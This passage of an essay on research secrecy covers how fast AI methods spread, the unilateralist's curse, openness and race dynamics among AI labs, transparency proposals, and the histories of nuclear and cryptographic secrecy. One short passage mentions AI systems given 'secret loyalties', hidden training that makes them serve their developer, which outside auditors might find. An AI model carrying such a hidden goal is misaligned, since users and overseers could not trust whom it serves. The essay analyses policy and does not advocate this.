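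Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two examples of fast imitation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, despite limited public information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less computing power. Both were famous successes that other groups wanted to copy, so they probably spread faster than most. A method that a lab never reveals could stay secret much longer, and outsiders wouldn't know to count it.

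Epoch AI at first estimated that open-weight models take an average of three months to match the best closed ones, and later found a lag of four months for the period since January 2026. The lag is longer for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

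These lags are only a rough guide to how long methods stay secret. A follower that learns a method immediately may still need three months to train a model with it. On the other hand, the lags are measured from the closed model's release, so they leave out any time its developer spent using it privately.

Even so, a typical software repair takes weeks, so a lead of four to seven months is long enough to be useful.

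A lab can lengthen its lead by keeping its model private as well as its method, because competitors then can't train their own models on the model's answers. Epoch AI considers this kind of training, called distillation, the most promising way for labs with little computing power to keep up. It thinks distillation may cut the computing power they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

Secret methods may matter less at the top of the field than the companies' behaviour suggests. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), three researchers at MIT, analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They found that some developers used computing more efficiently than others. Among the best models, however, 80–90% of the differences in performance came from the amount of computing used in training. Proprietary techniques mattered more among weaker models. The leading labs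 may already know most of one another's methods, in which case they gain little by hiding the next one. We can't infer from the study how large the gaps would be if no method had ever spread.

### One group can end the secrecy

Once several groups have the same result, it stays secret only if all of them keep quiet. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each group independently publishes with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one of *n* groups publishes is

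1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 27% for three groups and 65% for ten, even though each group is 90% likely to say nothing.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can take a harmful action even when every group means well. In the paper's model, each group estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, makes a random error and acts if its estimate is positive. The most optimistic group therefore decides for everyone. If the action's net harm equals the typical error, each group has a 16% chance of misjudging it as good. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

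Students ended OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model by publishing their own copy. The physicist Frédéric Joliot had done something similar in 1939, when he refused to withhold his research on nuclear fission.

The result depends on the groups deciding separately. If all ten follow one leader, the chance of publication falls to 10%, and if they form two blocs, it is 19%. But a lab that expects its competitors to publish has less reason to wait. If this raises each group's probability of publishing from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes is 89%.

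Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups talk to one another, or vote and accept the result. Groups that can't communicate should demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a lone group should act if its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but with four groups, each should wait until its estimate is as large as the typical error. Few labs could do this calculation for a real paper, so talking is more practical. Talking worked in 2019, when Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private after hearing the arguments against releasing it.

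Giving too many people a veto blocks harmless research. If any of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, then 65% of harmless papers are never published. Companies that make researchers convince several colleagues before publishing should expect to block some harmless papers this way.

History gives a reason to doubt that groups should defer to one another. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries, and that their rule might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. They add that scientists once deferred too much to authority but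 now win prizes for being first, so they need less encouragement to act alone. This description fits machine learning well. Companies in the field also have commercial reasons to release their work, which Bostrom and colleagues' model leaves out.

### Does openness make the race more dangerous?

Publishing can be risky even if no one misuses the research, because it helps competitors catch up. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to be good in the near term, since more people could use existing technology cheaply. But he worried about its effect later, when companies might be close to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

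If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data. Suppose the leader finishes a very powerful system but needs six more months to make it safe. With a two-year lead it can wait, but with a two-month lead it would fall behind a less careful developer. A developer with a short lead could also fall behind if the safe version of its system runs far more slowly than the unsafe one. The more developers are near the front, the more likely at least one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

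The leading AI developers may already be only months apart. Open models trail closed ones by an average of four months, and some closed competitors are closer than that, so a six-month delay in publishing research would be longer than these gaps. But if computing power explains most of the differences between frontier models, withholding research won't restore a long lead.

Bostrom thought labs should share their safety techniques and be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. Openness about what their systems can do would help governments prepare, but it might also make competitors race harder. He suggested that a project could publish its algorithms and code while dangerous AI was far off, since early results would spread anyway, and stop later.

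A lab that can stop sharing whenever it likes gives others little assurance that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, was open early on and later became closed.

### The case for letting everyone look

Bostrom also gave a good argument for outside scrutiny. Developers can easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe, but less easily about what it can do, because it either completes a task or fails. Outsiders who don't share the developers' hopes may therefore improve safety more than they improve performance.

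Openness can also keep a few large organisations from controlling AI. Bostrom uses a simple model in which building an AI takes several key ideas. Suppose it takes three, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of 0.1 a year. A lone researcher working in secret has less than a 0.1% chance of finding all three within a year, while a secret group of ten has about a 25% chance, nearly 300 times as high. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the group is only about ten times as likely as the lone researcher to find it first.

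This advantage for small groups shrinks if they can't afford the computing power. Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check, since AIs built from the same published code might share the same flaw.

In July 2026, *AI 2040*, by the non-profit AI Futures Project, introduced Plan A, a much more ambitious proposal for openness. The American and Chinese governments would agree to slow AI development, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

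Plan A relies on "total research transparency", which Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*. The public could see almost anything that an AI company's researchers could see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run the same experiments. Model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private. Meta did nearly the reverse in its October 2026 release, making the weights public and keeping the training method private.

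Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models, and spent months collecting information from AI companies for a public report. METR had to justify every question in advance by showing how it related to the risk of losing control of AI, so it couldn't simply ask companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and press officers checked the answers, and companies could redact whatever they liked. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence, and when others saw it they quickly raised points METR had missed.

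With total transparency, outsiders wouldn't need to guess in advance what would matter. They could look for secret loyalties, hidden training that makes an AI serve its developer's interests. Governments could also write simpler rules, since anyone could see whether a company was following them. Cotra expects the best checkers to be researchers at rival companies, who understand the technology and gain from exposing a competitor's mistakes.

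Hall and colleagues list the usual objections to transparency, including trade secrets, national security and public safety. Cotra accepts that the first two are serious here, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

Open research would also help secret projects. *AI 2040* describes a hypothetical breakthrough in models that keep learning while people use them. Everyone sees it and argues in public about whether to allow it, but people running hidden projects see it too, and for them it is "a huge gift". Governments could later ban the method, but people would still know about it.

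The agreement to slow down matters more to Plan A than the openness does. Bostrom objected that openness stops a leader from pausing, because others would overtake it. If the US and China limit everyone's pace and can check that the limits hold, the leader can pause without losing its place. Without such a deal, publishing every method would mostly help the followers catch up, making the race even closer.

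Cotra doubts that governments will get total transparency and expects a more limited system of outside auditors. METR is trying to develop such a system. AI companies would keep most of their secrets, but the auditors would still have to work out what to ask for.

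## Why did nuclear physics become secret?

At the start of 1939 nuclear physics was about as open as machine learning later became. Researchers in Paris, Berlin, Copenhagen and New York read the same journals and raced to publish first. By the end of 1940 American physicists had stopped publishing anything revealing about uranium, and in 1946 Congress put much of the subject under a secrecy law. Physicists began the secrecy themselves, before the US government took much interest in their work.

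In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons, particles from the cores of atoms, could turn uranium into much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium atoms were splitting in two and releasing a lot of energy, a process called fission. If each split also released new neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction. If two neutrons from every split each caused another, the number of splits would double at each step, and after 80 steps nearly a kilogram of uranium would have split, all in about a millionth of a second. In January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released any neutrons.

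### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. They also suspected that he was after money.

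Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission. The leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University there was Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy, who answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own interest in fission but not mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

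The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi thought publishing was part of scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French paper, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released by each split, which a chain reaction depended on.

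On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to prove who had been first, but journals would delay printing them until everyone was sure they could do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan had a real chance, because two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that it would work.

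Joliot cabled back that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington laboratory's experiments. Szilard replied that those experiments concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron. Joliot still chose to publish. He wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he agreed with the principle, but that journals and newspapers were already publishing articles on how much energy fission might release. He added that an agreement could work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research.

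Joliot's colleagues later remembered other reasons for his refusal. They wanted money to develop nuclear power and feared losing it if someone else published first. They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. As far as they could tell, the plan came from two refugees who were marginal figures in American physics. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the US government's history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*, but that explanation doesn't match Joliot's cables.

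On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper prompted a British physicist to warn his government, and scientists in Germany to write to the education ministry and the army. Weart's conclusion that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously" seems too strong. Joliot was right that laboratories outside the agreement could do the same experiments, and the British research that began that spring later helped persuade Washington that a bomb was possible.

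Szilard didn't give up, and in July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up and that physicists might later be able to establish "a sort of second line of defense".

### How the journals fell silent

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing research with military uses, but American scientists kept publishing it. President Roosevelt set up a small uranium committee after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had helped write, but the committee did nothing about secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

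Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a nuclear reactor, which runs a chain reaction at a steady rate, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard saw that secrecy hurt young physicists more than famous ones, and proposed a special fund to compensate them.

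In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that ordinary uranium inside a reactor would become, in several steps, a new element that splits easily. This element, plutonium, offered an easier route to a bomb than uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. Szilard got Turner to delay the paper. But on 15 June *Physical Review* printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley on making element 93, the first step on Turner's route. They hadn't connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain, which was already at war, protested its publication.

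By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a way to screen such papers. Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner had convinced Breit of the danger, and Breit's recent election to the National Academy of Sciences gave him a standing that Szilard lacked. In the spring of 1940, Breit proposed that the National Research Council, the Academy's advisory arm, review sensitive papers before publication. The resulting committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit ran the uranium section. In the interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), he recalled describing the section's subject as isotopes (different forms of the same element) to avoid mentioning uranium.

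When editors had doubts about a paper, they sent Breit a copy. He usually mailed it to the other committee members, collected their opinions and told the editor whether to print it. The committee approved harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of people working on the problem. Breit said he expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

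The scheme had no legal backing. It worked partly because nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, John Tate of *Physical Review*, and partly because the German army was overrunning France in the same weeks. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

| Result | Date | What the scientists did with it |
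|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Published it |
| A reactor could run on uranium and graphite | February 1940 | Withheld it |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Spring 1940 | Withheld it |
| A fairly small amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb | Spring 1940 | Told the British government in secret |
| Uranium can turn into element 93 | June 1940 | Published it |
| A reactor could make a new element that splits easily | May 1940 | Withheld it until 1946 |
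| Plutonium exists | Early 1941 | Withheld it until 1946 |

Breit's promise about dates mattered to the authors, and the journal kept it. In January 1941 McMillan, Glenn Seaborg and two colleagues submitted evidence of what they suspected was plutonium. Their paper, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), appeared with a printed note giving the date the journal had received it. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Most researchers who withhold an idea have to give up the credit for it, but they
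still got theirs after five years of secrecy.

### What the silence hid and what it revealed

The most valuable result the physicists withheld may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, so a reactor like theirs needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap and slowed neutrons well, and in the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, took Szilard's side this time, and Fermi withheld it.

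In January 1941 two physicists in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, reported a much higher neutron absorption for graphite. The usual explanation is that their graphite was impure. One boron atom absorbs about as many slow neutrons as 200,000 carbon atoms, so five boron atoms in a million are enough to double graphite's absorption. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Americans had identified boron as the main problem and worked with their suppliers to remove it.

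The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which is made with a rarer, heavier form of hydrogen. Nearly all of it came from one plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943, and the Germans never got enough. Fermi's team started the first reactor, which used graphite, in Chicago in December 1942, but the Germans never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Other historians are more doubtful. Mark Walker, who wrote a history of the German project, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had warned the army about the impurities. The army knew that purer graphite might work but expected heavy water to be cheaper. In 1942 it decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the project stayed small. With Fermi's figure, the Germans might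 have built a working reactor, but for a bomb they would still have needed enormous factories that their government had decided not to build.

An attentive reader could also infer secret work from the absence of papers. In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium occasionally splits on its own, and *Physical Review* printed a short report. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flerov went to a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and no recent papers on fission by any leading American physicist. It was unlikely that they had all lost interest at once, so Flerov concluded that they were working in secret. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

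Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, so Flerov's letter was only one of several warnings. Breit's committee could not easily have prevented his inference, because that would have required a steady supply of harmless fission papers by the same well-known physicists.

### Why the government could take over

Breit's arrangement still formally existed in June 1945, but there was almost nothing left to review because most American physicists had gone into war work. The Army had taken charge of the bomb project in 1942. Besides guards, fences and censors, it had several advantages that no later government has had over computer scientists.

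The war made researchers willing to accept rules they would have fought in peacetime. The government was also almost the only employer in the field. It controlled both the money and the material, so physicists who disliked its rules had nowhere else in the country to do large experiments with uranium.

Rich uranium ore came from only a few places, mainly one mine in the Belgian Congo. Making useful amounts of uranium-235 or plutonium required huge plants, which the Army could fence off. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak. Someone who had read all the project's papers would still have been years away from a bomb.

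Fission research was also fairly easy to censor. Nuclear power stations were years away, so the weapon was the obvious use for most of the research, and no company lost customers when papers were withheld.

The Army divided the work so that people learned only what their own jobs required. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were making an atomic weapon (Shapin 2021, *Loose Talk*). Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, argued that senior scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory would make little progress unless they could discuss problems across specialities, and he won an exception for them.

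Officials also kept the bomb secret from others in their own government, partly because they feared that Congress would think it a waste of money. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, counted seven members of Congress who officially knew about it. Harry Truman learned the secret only when he became president.

### The Atomic Energy Act and restricted data

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report after its author, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it in translation. The report explained the basic physics, how the project was organised, and how hard it was to produce the materials. It left out implosion, the method the Nagasaki bomb used to squeeze plutonium with explosives, as Inference (2021) notes. Scientists knew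 from the report what they could safely discuss. Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) explains that officials wanted both to inform public debate and to protect the remaining secrets.

Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish what they learned. They started from the Smyth Report, worked out what they could beyond it, and had a book ready in early 1946, but the War Department objected. Former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept" because physicists in other countries could work it out too.

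The law was still unclear when Tate wanted to print the papers his journal had withheld. In March 1946 he gave the president of the American Physical Society a chance to stop 18 of them, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Richard Tolman, who had recently led the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, advised that the authors owned their articles and that no law required anyone to ask permission to publish, but he still thought it wise to ask in case an article violated the Espionage Act. Many of the papers, including those on plutonium, came out in April.

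Congress removed much of that freedom with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. It defined restricted data as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it. The AEC could release information once it decided that publication would not harm national security.

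Until then it was secret, whoever had produced it, so a professor with no government contract could in principle create a state secret by writing down their own work. People later called such information "born secret". Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, points out that even scientists in allied countries could break the law.

People who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death. People who only had reason to believe that passing it on would injure the country or help a foreign one could go to prison for up to ten years.

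The AEC found the law awkward to apply. Censoring a magazine article confirmed that it contained real secrets, and approving one seemed to vouch for its contents, so the AEC usually said "no comment". In 1950, however, it made *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue in which the physicist Hans Bethe discussed the hydrogen bomb. *Inference*'s reviewer, who knew Bethe, insists that the article gave nothing away, but the AEC thought that the mere fact of someone like Bethe writing on the subject was revealing.

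Private inventors could unknowingly do work that the law made secret. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who was working with a private company, applied for three patents on fusion, which produces energy by joining light atoms. Officials told him his work was classified. Weapons scientists had already come up with similar ideas in secret, so Brueckner couldn't find out who had been first.

Parts of the field later reopened. Companies needed access to secret research to build nuclear power stations, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own reactors under licence. Governments released a great deal of reactor research at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, and research on fusion power at a second Geneva conference in 1958. The Americans had more to learn about fusion from the Russians than to teach them, so secrecy had probably slowed American research more than it had protected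 it. Weapon designs and some methods of enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235) stayed secret.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a former air force pilot who opposed nuclear weapons and had no security clearance. He had used encyclopedias and other public sources, visited weapons plants and asked scientists questions. According to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, campaigners like Morland believed that exposing such secrets would serve democracy and peace.

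The government asked a federal court for a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which US courts rarely allow. In March Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order and then a preliminary injunction. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He weighed the damage a mistaken ban would do to free speech against the possibility that publication would lead to nuclear war.

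Because Morland had used public sources, the government had to argue that facts anyone could read became secret when someone put them together. It also had to tell the court that his account was accurate enough to be dangerous, which confirmed much of what he had guessed. Then a researcher found a detailed weapons report that officials had declassified by mistake on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on bombs, described the design in a long letter, which a Madison newspaper printed on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

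The injunction had held for about six months, but no appeals court ever ruled on it. Courts never settled whether the ban was constitutional, or whether the government can treat information as born secret when a private citizen works it out from public sources. The law stayed in force even though the secret had got out. Michael Falcone, reviewing Wellerstein's book in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), thinks officials often acted out of weakness, because they knew the courts might dismantle the whole system.

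### Was nuclear secrecy inevitable, and did it work?

In his reply to the reviewers, Wellerstein argues that the American system of nuclear secrecy came out of "very human decisions", whereas many people assume that a weapon this dangerous had to produce such a system. He also argues that the reasons for secrecy kept changing. Physicists first wanted to keep Germany from thinking about chain reactions. Officials later wanted to stop Congress from cancelling the project, surprise Japan, stay ahead of the Soviet Union and keep bombs from terrorists.

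In September 1945 Truman said that there was no "precious secret" to steal. The next year a US government plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed international control of uranium and thorium, whose ores are needed for nuclear fuel, after which "knowledge will become general". Its supporters had a good practical argument, since thousands of tons of ore are much harder to hide than a formula. But the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. In 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and the case persuaded American politicians that knowledge was what they had to guard.

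Some secrecy would probably have survived under any plan. Every country with nuclear weapons keeps their designs secret, and only the United States has published anything like the Smyth Report. The United States was unusual in making a whole subject secret by law, including what private citizens discover.

Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly for long. Some scientists had predicted in 1945 that other countries could have the bomb within five years, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Soviet engineers had information from Fuchs, but they still had to determine the properties of their own materials, because these differed from the American ones. Nobody knows how much spying sped up the Soviet project or how much American secrecy delayed it.

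Secrecy also did little to stop people from spreading what they knew. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer captured by the Soviets in the war, designed a far more efficient centrifuge for enriching uranium while he was their prisoner. They released him in 1956, and he took the design west. Iran's centrifuges are modified versions of it. Enriched uranium is still much harder to get than the design of a simple bomb, and Wellerstein thinks nuclear weapons should be technically easy to control because making them takes such large facilities. For political reasons, governments have not fully controlled them.

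The AEC also quietly extended secrecy to information that might harm its position, including details of experiments in which scientists injected patients with plutonium without their knowledge or consent. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released those details in the 1990s. According to Harris, the department declassified more information under her than it and its predecessors had in their entire previous history.

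Wellerstein finds only one simple answer in this history for today's arguments about virology or AI, which is that secrecy systems are "easier to create than to un-create". Congress has amended the definition of restricted data since 1946 but has never abolished the category.

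## Why could the US government not keep cryptography secret?

Congress never passed a law for cryptography like the nuclear secrecy law of 1946. For a long time it hardly needed one, because until the 1970s nearly everyone in the United States who understood the most advanced codes worked for the government, mostly at the NSA (National Research Council, *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy*, 1996). By 2000, universities taught the subject openly, researchers published new codes without asking permission, and companies could sell strong encryption to most of the world.

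### The NSA's near-monopoly

President Truman created the NSA in 1952 by a secret memorandum. It protects the government's own messages and tries to read other countries'. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains why both jobs gave it reasons to dislike outside research. A foreign government might read a paper and adopt a code that the NSA couldn't break, or realise that its present code was weak. Outsiders might also find flaws in American encryption machines, some of which had been in service since soon after the Second World War. The agency could lose valuable intelligence. During arms talks in 1972, for example, it read the Soviet Union's secret negotiating positions, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984).

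People outside government had little to read about cryptography. Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of secrecy in 1949, but few academics took it up. In 1967 the journalist David Kahn published *The Codebreakers*, a history of more than a thousand pages. The NSA had tried to stop its publication, and Kahn agreed to cut a few passages about the agency's work with the British. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes that Kahn gave fifty pages to the NSA and its eavesdropping but only ten to its work protecting communications. Businesses would soon need that kind of protection, and in 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to secure the messages from its cash dispensers.

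### A public standard with a short key

The US government also wanted to encrypt its own unclassified computer records. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked companies to propose a code that all federal agencies could use. IBM had one, and the NSA gave its designer, Walter Tuchman, a security clearance so that he and the agency could improve it together.

According to the NSA's declassified internal history, people inside the agency disagreed about helping with a public code, because a good one might spread to foreign governments and drug traffickers. But the agency had recently learned that the Soviet Union was listening to the phone calls of American officials and defence companies on a large scale, and it decided that protecting them mattered more. It then tried to reduce the risk by asking IBM for a shorter key.

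A key is the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message. A *k*-bit key (one with *k* binary digits) has 2ᵏ possible values, and an eavesdropper with enough computers can try them all. IBM planned a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. That allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 256 times as many as 48 bits would have allowed and 1/256 as many as 64 bits.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became official in 1977. Academics suspected it had a hidden weakness, and some thought a $9 million machine could find the keys. In a 1979 speech, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, called the claim that the agency had weakened DES "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, calls Inman's statements misleading at best, since the agency had pushed for a shorter key. The NSA had also made DES stronger against an attack method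 that few outsiders knew about. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

With DES, as with all earlier codes, the sender and receiver needed the same key and had to exchange it safely before they could talk. A group of 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys for each pair to have its own. In public-key cryptography, each person has two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the matching private key unlocks it, so people can communicate safely without meeting first.

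Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea in November 1976 in "New Directions in Cryptography". They also gave a way for two people to agree on a shared key over a line that others could hear. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to lock and unlock messages with two keys, now called RSA after their initials:

locked message = *m*ᵉ mod *n*

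original message = (locked message)ᵈ mod *n*

Here *m* is the message, written as a number, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The public key is *e* and *n*, and the private key is *d*. The receiver makes *n* by multiplying two prime numbers, such as 3 and 11, which gives 33. With these primes, *e* can be 3 and *d* can be 7. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who could split *n* into its primes could easily calculate *d*. Anyone can split 33, but nobody knew a fast way to split a number with 200 digits.

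British government researchers had already discovered public-key cryptography in secret. James Ellis, at the eavesdropping agency GCHQ, described the idea in January 1970. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), Clifford Cocks described a version of RSA in which *e* equals *n*. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson then found Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. GCHQ did not publish the papers until December 1997. Diffie accepted that the British had made the same discovery, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

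Cocks's method became public in less than four years, although GCHQ's secrecy kept him from getting credit for 24. The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had no access to classified work, but still considered their technique classified. If their paper had been about nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act might have made it illegal. No such law covered codes, so the NSA had to look for other ways to stop publication.

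### The Meyer letter

In a July 1977 letter, Joseph Meyer warned the IEEE, the professional society for electrical engineers, that the papers on codes planned for its October symposium at Cornell University might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting weapons. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* soon found out that he worked for the NSA.

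US export regulations put cipher machines on the same list as missiles and required a licence to export them. They also covered "technical data", which someone could export just by describing it to a foreigner. The definition of technical data was so broad that, as a federal appeals court pointed out in another case, it included even the basic principles of the diesel engine, because people could use them to build military trucks. Breaking the rules could mean two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

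Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice about publishing. In a memo, Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the war, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too, and that bad commercial codes threatened national security. He had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but it wouldn't tell him. Schwartz thought publishing was legal, but warned Hellman that although Stanford would defend him in court, he would have to serve any prison sentence himself.

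Two of the papers were by Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. Schwartz advised against letting them speak, because Stanford could more easily justify defending a professor than a student. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on stage while Hellman presented their work, and nobody prosecuted any of them.

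A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. But the NSA's history shows that he had already promoted the idea inside the agency, which was considering it along with other ways to keep cryptography from going public.

The government's own lawyers then undermined the threat. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told President Carter's science adviser that using the rules to stop private researchers from publishing ideas about codes was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The office's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) shows that it still had serious doubts six years later. The office worried, for example, that a university lecturer might need a licence to discuss unclassified work.

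These opinions didn't bind a court, and the rules could still frighten people. Pierce reports that in August 1982 officials used the rules to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The cryptographers had a professor and a university willing to take the risk, and newspapers that supported them.

### Secrecy orders and research grants

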